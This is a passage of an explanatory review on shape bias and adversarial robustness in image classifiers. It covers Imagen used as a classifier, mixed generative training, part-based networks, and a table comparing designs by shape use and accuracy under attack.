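$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\,\big\|\eta - \eta_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,y)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with noise of strength $t$, and $\eta_\theta$ is the generator's prediction.

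Jaini and colleagues, who reported Imagen's shape bias of 99%, suggested that the generative objective or the noise used in training could be responsible. In support of the noise explanation, they found that training a ResNet-50 on pictures with this kind of noise raised its shape bias to 78%. But much of Imagen's advantage probably comes from shrinking pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, as Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiments suggest.

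Like blurring, shrinking an image removes fine patterns but leaves broader ones. An attacker can change whole blocks of neighbouring pixels by 8/255 in the same direction, and those changes survive. Shrinking cuts the number of values from 150,528 to 12,288, so in the linear argument the attack's advantage over random noise falls from about 388 to 111, which is still large. A thorough attack takes a lot of computation because the classifier uses random noise and needs many runs per label. An attack that uses less computation could easily fail and make the classifier look robust.

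The newest evidence separates the generative objective from the architecture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* trained 11 versions of the same kind of network, with different mixtures of the two objectives. The network's score $f(x)[y]$ for each label serves both purposes, because

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term on the right rewards correct labels, and the second rewards the network for assigning high probability to real pictures. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure modelling of pictures.

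Shape bias rose with $\alpha$, reaching nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. The researchers suggest that a classifier can succeed with local textures, while a model of whole pictures has to capture how those textures fit together. All the ImageNet versions used the same frozen image encoder, so its compression cannot explain the differences between them. These results are better evidence than Imagen's score that a generative objective itself encourages networks to use shape.

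Human alignment peaked at mixtures on all six benchmarks. The image regions important to the network best matched those important to people at $\alpha = 0.3$, while its uncertainty about ambiguous pictures best matched people's at $\alpha = 0.8$. None of the benchmarks included an adversarial attack, and the researchers warn that human alignment does not guarantee robustness.

Adjusting a cue-conflict image step by step, towards one to which the network assigned a higher probability, could also raise shape bias at test time. The same procedure might remove an adversarial perturbation. But Athalye and colleagues broke similar defences, which used image generators to clean up attacked pictures, so testing this one would require an attack that takes the clean-up into account.

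### The designs compared

The table lists the main results. Shape bias is available for only some designs, so the second column gives the closest measure for the others. The accuracies don't provide a ranking because they use different categories and budgets.

| Design | Use of shape | Accuracy under attack | Strength of evaluation | Likely source of any gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 4.7 points above ResNet-50 on stylised pictures | 0% at 4/255; 35.5% with adversarial training | Strong | Smooth activation function, augmentation |
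| ViT-22B | Shape bias 87% | Not part of the shape-bias comparison | None in that comparison | Unknown |
| Capsule networks | Built to check the pose of parts | No reported advantage | Mostly tests of deformation | None established |
| ROCK | 45.9% "person" for people with dog texture, against 22.8% | 5.7% at 2/255, ten categories | Moderate: adaptive, but the rules have no gradient | Denser labels, parts and rules |
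| Sitawarin and colleagues' part-based network | 45.7% on stylised pictures, against 40.6% | 39.2% at 8/255 with adversarial training, against 37.7% | Strong | Architecture and additional labels |
| ResNet-50 with PartImageNet++ labels | Learns to outline parts | 39.1% at 4/255 with adversarial training, against 38.1% | Strong | Part labels |
| VOneNet | Local edges only | "Only slightly robust" | Standard attacks | Filters combined with noise |
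| Imagen as a classifier | Shape bias 99% | Not part of the shape-bias comparison | None in that comparison | Shape bias largely from shrinking the picture |
| Mixed generative training | Shape bias near 70% | Not among the six benchmarks | None in that study | Shape bias from the generative objective |

ROCK provides the best evidence that parts can help without adversarial training, but only against tiny perturbations, and some of its gain came from labelling whole objects. The contributions of different methods are easier to compare at 4/255, where researchers have tested ResNet-50 thoroughly. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised the network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 26.4%, and a smoother activation function added 9 points. In Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments, supervision from hundreds of thousands of hand-drawn parts added about one point.
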